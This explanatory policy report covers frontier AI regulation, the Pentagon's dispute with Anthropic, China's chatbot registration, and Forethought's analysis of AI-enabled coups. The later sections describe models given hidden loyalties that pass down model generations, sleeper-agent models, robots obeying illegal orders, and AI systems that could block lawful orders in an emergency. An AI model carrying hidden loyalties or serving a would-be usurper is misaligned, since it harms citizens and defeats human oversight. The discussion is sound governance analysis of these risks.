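Businesses that can run an open model on their own computers depend less on any one company, so rules that discouraged such models would make leading developers harder to displace. But developers cannot recall a dangerous open model, which is the best argument for strict tests before release. Lawmakers may have to accept either more entrenched developers or a greater risk from dangerous models.

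### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is the Carnegie Endowment's proposal to regulate large developers as companies. Its example is a law covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. This law would cover a laboratory that spent that much but had no sales, which would escape the full duties of SB 53.

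Their main objection to compute thresholds is that training computation is an increasingly poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question, and a much smaller version that could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Training computation is also hard to count. Legislators would have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the computation an older model used to generate the training data. If states decided differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

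Lawmakers could instead regulate any model that shows dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for them. Some risks also come from a developer's conduct rather than its models, such as failing to protect a secret training method from spies. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a firm's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast it with medicines, which regulators can approve one at a time.

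Regulating companies would also avoid arguments over what counts as a new model. A developer could evade a required wait between models by calling each one an update of the last. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, it would have to report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities it had found, whatever it called its models.

A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. They are less confident about a future in which small companies can build models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A law for large companies would not cover those models, and they admit they have no very good answer to this.

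Less than three months after their paper appeared, California combined the two approaches in SB 53's pair of thresholds.

### Two formal models

Burnat and Davidson's model explains how a company can comply fully on paper and do little about harm. A vendor sells an AI system to a customer who would find it costly to switch. Authorities can fine the vendor only if someone produces evidence against it. The vendor makes its system just open enough to inspection to satisfy the customer's purchasing rules, because more openness would bring costs and possible fines but no extra sales. Until the risk reaches zero, the amount by which the vendor reduces it is

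e = P(H + Δ) / k.

P is the scale of the fine and k is how steeply the cost of safety work rises. H is the pressure created by evidence from the vendor's disclosures and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the pressure that independent auditors add.

In one example, P and k are both 1 and the initial risk of harm is 60 per cent. With a locked-in customer and no independent audits, H is 0.23 and the risk drops only to 37 per cent. Easier switching gives the customer more reason to monitor, which lowers the risk to 27 per cent. Adding strong independent audits eliminates the risk, and a Δ of about 0.42 would be enough to do so.

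In this model, the more entrenched a vendor is, the less it does about safety, but good audits can restrain it no matter how entrenched it is. But the model has only one vendor and treats the cost of switching as fixed, so it cannot be used to predict whether an audit law would drive out competitors. It also assumes that everyone knows the size of the risk, and its numbers are invented.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition among the developer's customers. One developer sells a model to several firms, which can add their own safety training. Competition leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because the firms do not pay it for the full benefit of its work.

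A minimum safety standard for the developer can shift costs to the developer without making the product safer. Suppose each firm that uses the developer's model wants 100 units of safety training in total. If the developer supplies 50, the firm adds the other 50, but if a law makes the developer supply 80, the firm adds only 20. The product becomes safer only if the law requires more than 100. In this case, a rule for the developer would save small businesses money, although Sacks fears that AI rules will burden them.

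In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce total safety, but a very strict one could make the developer leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and identical customers, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The model again has only one developer, so it cannot show whether a weaker competitor would leave first.

### What exemptions leave untouched

A high revenue or spending threshold largely solves the problem of fixed costs for start-ups, but regulatory capture is a separate problem. Mehta suggests helping small developers through duties that grow with a model's capability, free compliance software and grants. To guard against capture, he suggests disclosing officials' private meetings with companies, hiring experts who can check developers' claims, and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry.

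Exempting start-ups could even make regulatory capture easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. If a law covers only those companies, the regulator will deal with almost nobody else, and exempt start-ups will have little reason to follow its work. By the time a start-up grows past the threshold, its largest competitors may have helped to shape the rules and the regulator's habits.

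Mehta's proposals to hire technical experts and to temporarily bar former officials from the industry also conflict. Most people who have trained frontier models work for the companies the agency would regulate. An engineer whose skills may be out of date within a year will hesitate to join the agency if the law keeps her out of the industry for two years after she leaves. A shorter ban would make hiring easier, but officials might be more lenient with companies that could later hire them. Higher public salaries would help with both problems, though a government would struggle to match what the leading developers pay.

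Discretion is just as hard to remove because fixed thresholds go out of date, but an official who can change a threshold can also use that power to do favours. Mehta worries that a regulator might retaliate against a developer that had fallen out of political favour, or use safety reports for surveillance. He suggests allowing appeals to judges and having laws expire unless legislators renew them. An expiry date would limit a bad regulator, but it would also give the leading developers a regular chance to bargain for weaker rules.

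## Legal limits on governments that build or direct AI

Government efforts to build, own or direct frontier AI often lack the independent enforcement that kept some rulers within the law. California's attorney general can sue OpenAI if it breaks the state's frontier-model law. But if the US Defense Department misuses an AI model, the federal lawyers who would normally go to court work for the same president as the generals.

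Laws that restrain AI companies can add to the problem of government power over AI, because a statute that takes a decision away from a developer usually gives it to an official. Citizens may prefer this because they can vote a government out, but a government also has police, prisons and an army.

### A ban and the department to enforce it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

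A ban on precursor traits would limit developers more harshly than anything Amodei has proposed, but it would probably increase the federal government's authority. To enforce it, officials would have to examine unreleased models, find out who was running large training projects, and decide which systems violated the ban. A department with those duties would soon know more about the most advanced models than any single company does. It could also wipe out a product worth billions of dollars by ruling that a model had a forbidden trait.

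Such a ban would restrain the government too only if it applied firmly to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. If classified projects were exempt, or inspectors could not get into them, the government would be the only body able to continue the banned work. Supporters can answer that Congress could abolish a department or cut its budget, but has no such control over OpenAI.

Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Enforcing it would also require inspectors, and probably more intrusive ones, because developers use their models to build better models inside their own data centres.

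### A task force with no statute behind it

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Five days earlier he had signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Congress did not create the Force, and no statute defines its powers. Trump had not stated them either, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted.

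The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. The Force has mostly relied on warnings and agreements. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan for developers to report hacks and other failures to the government early. The Force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but their first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

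On 3 December, Trump's AI task force and the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed on deadlines for carrying it out. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is still not binding, so missing the deadline would not break any law.

Even so, developers have good reason to cooperate, because the Force's four leaders hold considerable power in their other jobs. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists their posts and reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

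| Leader | Other post | What that post controls |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Coordination of the intelligence agencies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Investigations of unfair competition and deception |
| Emil Michael | Undersecretary of defence | Military research and technology |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Federal personnel policy |

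A developer that ignored the Force might later face Ferguson as an investigator or Michael as a customer. Such pressure is hard to challenge in court because there may be no written order for a judge to overturn. A statute would give the Force more formal power, but it could also limit that power and let companies appeal.

The Force also has two aims that may conflict. Trump wants it to keep the United States in the lead, and Clayton has argued that "the risk of not being first is high". But it is supposed to find out when American models go wrong. A report of a serious problem might justify slowing a developer down, and Clayton would have reason to see the delay itself as dangerous.

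### What happened to atomic energy

Congress faced a similar choice after the Second World War and chose a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, which took over the wartime bomb project. The Act made the government the owner of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also prohibited patents on atomic weapons and made a wide range of nuclear information secret from the moment of discovery, even if the scientist who discovered it did not work for the government.

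The Act did limit part of the government by putting civilians instead of the military in charge. The army needed the president's permission to take weapons from the commission, and a joint committee of Congress, with nine members from each chamber, had a right to full information about the commission's work. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, mentions that the Federation of American Scientists supported the Act. Veterans of the bomb project had helped found the federation in 1945.

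Legal limits on the US nuclear program, such as civilian control, divided power within the government but barely reduced what the government as a whole could do. The United States had about ten atomic bombs in 1946 and more than 18,000 nuclear weapons in 1960. Civilian control did not stop this build-up, though it may have prevented some uses of the weapons.

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, and told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the industry and protect the public from it. Two years later, the commission's safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit could operate safely. The commission withheld their report from the public and approved construction anyway, as Walker and Wellock recount in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010). Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though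 nobody outside the plant was harmed.

The commission's control of information also made it hard to sue the government. Utah ranchers whose sheep died by the thousands after atomic tests in 1953 sued and lost, having depended on the government for much of the evidence. In 1982 the same judge concluded that government witnesses and lawyers had deceived him, but an appeals court overturned that finding.

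By the early 1970s, even many supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, two decades after giving it these conflicting tasks. It assigned licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to another agency. The joint committee could have pressed for the split earlier, but its members had become some of nuclear power's strongest advocates. Legislators with exclusive access to a secret project can easily come to share its aims.

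Atomic energy was easier to monopolise than AI would be, because the government had built the industry itself and uranium is bulky and traceable. Frontier AI began in private companies, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on rented computers. A government that wanted as much control over AI would have to take over companies, or direct them through contracts and threats.

### Anthropic's two conditions

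The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

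In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic refused because it considered Claude not ready for safe use in either role.

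Trump and Hegseth then went much further than cancelling a contract. They declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's evidence for these measures "slim."

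The Defense Department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on federal procurement |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
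| Main ruling | August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

The wording of the statutes may help explain the different results. The military statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and an American company with a government contract hardly fits that description. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under that law. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

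Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (petition summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still under way in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

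The best argument for the government is that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, as America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* holds. A supplier that can withhold or alter its technology puts soldiers at risk even if it means no harm. Few people would want the maker of a radar system to decide which aircraft the air force may track.

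But this argument supports changing suppliers much better than it supports forbidding defence contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. It also assumes that the law already limits officials enough to make "any lawful use" a real restriction. Forethought points out that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. The department could therefore widen what its AI contracts permit without asking Congress or the supplier.

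The September ruling rested partly on the idea that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. In April, the same judges had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime supply, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. By this reasoning, courts will give a government the most latitude in military uses of AI, where abuse could do the most damage.

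The dispute also shows that a contract does little to restrain a government that can choose other suppliers. Anthropic could refuse to remove its conditions, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying a model without them. Other developers have now seen the possible consequences of refusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has left contractors less certain of their position. Emil Michael, who represented the Pentagon in the talks and pressed for Anthropic's exclusion, is also building the Super Intelligence Force's reporting system, so Anthropic would report its failures to him.

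### Registration in China

China's main rules on generative AI place many duties on companies and hardly any on the state. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, keeps the register.

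A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that the assessment should cover, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The company must compile one set of questions that its model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all.

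China's registration system for AI services is a case of rule by law. It gives officials a say over the output of every public chatbot, but it does not apply to systems that developers keep from the public, so a police force could use an unregistered model to search for dissidents. The system evidently did not reserve the market for a few favoured companies, since the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

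American developers report to the Super Intelligence Force voluntarily, whereas Chinese companies need official approval to launch a public chatbot. The two countries differ more in their courts. Anthropic won one of its two cases against the Defense Department, while a Chinese developer that lost its registration would have little reason to expect a judge to overrule the Communist Party.

### When nobody is left to refuse

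Courts and presidents both depend on other people to carry out their orders. When the president of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused to carry out orders. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems could do all their jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone's consent.

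A simple calculation illustrates how much this protection may depend on numbers. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent.

If obedient AI systems replace 18 of 20 officials, and each of the remaining two has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that both obey is 0.9², or 81 per cent. Real officials do not decide independently, since one refusal may encourage or frighten others, but that is a further reason to want many people involved.

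Davidson and his co-authors describe how a leader could obtain disloyal machines without openly asking for them. In one scenario, the armed forces hurriedly buy robots during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, and the robots obey some illegal orders. In another, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. No law forbids giving the next generation of models a hidden loyalty to the chief executive, so the system does this when told to.

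Hidden loyalties could pass from one generation of models to the next until they reached military systems. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular signal appears. The third danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups* is that a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, planning and designing weapons. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

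The argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and its most alarming version also needs robots that can replace soldiers. Armed forces may be slow to trust such robots. People would also have to buy and install them, which would give officials time to object. Officials might not recognise that chance, though, because each purchase could look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

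Legal limits on government AI matter even if a government automates only part of its army. Forethought notes that Claude reportedly assisted with targeting in the conflict with Iran. The American wiretapping programme of 2001 changed after several senior officials prepared to resign. If software had reviewed the programme's legality and accepted whatever opinion the president's chosen lawyer gave it, no officials would have threatened to resign.

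### Building refusal back in

As one remedy, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them to break it. They call agents that would commit any crime for their masters "AI henchmen", and would apply especially strict requirements to agents that exercise government power. A law-following system might refuse illegal orders more reliably than an official, since it has no career or family to protect.

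Thousands of copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, so a mistake in training could lead all of them to obey an unlawful order that they would otherwise refuse. Someone must also decide which laws the model should follow and whose interpretation it should accept. A model that deferred to the government's own lawyers would refuse very little, while one that relied on its own reading of the constitution might block a lawful order in an emergency. Forethought suggests a more modest requirement that AI systems not help to undermine the constitutional order, though it concedes that this too would be hard to assess.

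In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that democracies should rule out AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He was less absolute about fully autonomous weapons, which might help defend democracies, but he feared a drone army with too few "fingers on the button". He also suggested new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, because old protections were not designed for machines that can analyse everything the state can record.

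Forethought suggests limiting how much force any one person can command with autonomous weapons and requiring several people to authorise their use. If no officer could direct more than 500 armed robots, a plotter who wanted 10,000 would need 20 officers. The limit works only if it is built into the machines and the plotter cannot change their software. Forethought also suggests restricting where autonomous weapons can operate, to make them harder to use against domestic opponents.

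Congress and the courts would need good AI systems of their own to supervise an automated executive branch. Forethought mentions an executive order that gives parts of the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If Congress's auditors get each model a month after the agencies they audit, their reviews may always be a month behind. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing capabilities among several independent bodies and buying military AI from more than one supplier. Wider access to dangerous models also creates more places from which someone could steal them, so legislators might reasonably give Congress and the courts supervised access instead of copies.

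Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties by examining a model, its training data and the code that produced it. But the White House accord does not require the companies' auditors to check how the Pentagon uses a model it has bought. The developers often cannot check either, because government contracts commonly forbid them to keep any usage data. Anthropic's two conditions would thus have depended heavily on the Pentagon's honesty, unless Claude itself refused to violate them.

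To close this gap, Forethought would require agencies to log their use of AI and preserve the logs as federal records. Software could send suspicious cases to a congressional committee or to a court like the one that approves national security wiretaps. Whistleblowers in secret programmes would get a clearer right to speak to Congress. These logs could make an automated agency easier to inspect than one staffed by people, since officials rarely write down everything they consider. But a president could also use detailed logs to find disloyal staff, and a committee could become as friendly to the agency it oversees as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

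Congress could attach many of these rules to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. A president is less likely to veto a bill that funds the armed forces than a separate law about AI. The Democratic majorities in the new Congress will also have a reason to look closely at how a Republican president uses AI, though their interest in doing so might fade if a Democrat became president.

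### Would safeguards help a central project?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government builds one anyway, they want it to be "coup-proof". Forethought has called for a public plan for such a project, prepared in advance, with power divided among several parties on a governing board, compulsory outside audits, an expiry date, and overseers who can see classified work. The plan would also guarantee access so that no one company ended up in control.

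Such a plan might make a central project more likely. Legislators who would reject a project without limits could vote for one with a respectable board and an audit report, and engineers who would refuse to join a secret military programme might join this one. If Holmes is right that limits bring a ruler money and cooperation, the project would be more powerful than one without limits, and especially dangerous if someone later removed them.

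The reply is that a government may start a central project whether or not anyone has designed safeguards for it. It would probably do so in a crisis, when officials reach for whatever plan already exists. Whether publishing a safer plan reduces the overall danger depends on how much more likely it makes the project and how much safer it makes it. If P and A are the chances of a project and of serious abuse once it exists, and P′ and A′ are the same chances after publication, the plan helps when

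P′ × A′ < P × A.

Suppose publishing a plan for a limited project raises the chance that the project happens from 20 to 30 per cent but cuts the chance of abuse, if it does, from 10 to 4 per cent. The overall risk falls from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent. If there is an even chance that leaders strip out the safeguards once the project is running, returning the chance of abuse to 10 per cent, the average chance of abuse is 7 per cent. The overall risk is then 2.1 per cent, slightly worse than with no plan. These figures are invented, and they ignore the greater damage that a more powerful project could do. On this reasoning, supporters of a limited project should worry most about how hard its limits would be to remove.

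*AI-Enabled Coups* accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that no one person can remove technically enforced terms of service or government oversight. The Anthropic case makes such terms look weaker than they did in 2025, because the Pentagon could exclude the company that insisted on them. A statute could make the terms harder to escape by requiring every capable supplier to have the same ones. It would also answer the complaint that unelected companies were making military policy.

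Too many limits on the state could be dangerous as well. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier use the idea of a "narrow corridor" between an overpowering state and an ineffective one to analyze AI as capable as humans. Governments could use such AI for more surveillance and control than any earlier despot could manage. But if companies, criminals and private citizens adopted it much faster than public agencies, the state might lose the ability to enforce its laws and the public's belief in its right to govern.

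Bullock and his co-authors examine these dangers in officials' decisions, the structure of agencies, and elections and other ways citizens influence policy. For example, a benefits office that replaced its caseworkers with one model might treat people more consistently, but it would lose the caseworker who notices that a rule makes no sense. Bullock and his co-authors favour institutions in which people keep meaningful control alongside AI, with technical safeguards and adaptable rules.

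Their argument counts against simply keeping AI out of government, because agencies need capable models to check what developers tell them. Forethought likewise accepts that its rules might slow the government's adoption of AI, and prefers safeguards that reduce capability only a little. Logging and shared command would probably reduce it less than a ban on military use, although requiring several people to approve each use of a weapon could be too slow against an enemy whose weapons need no approval.
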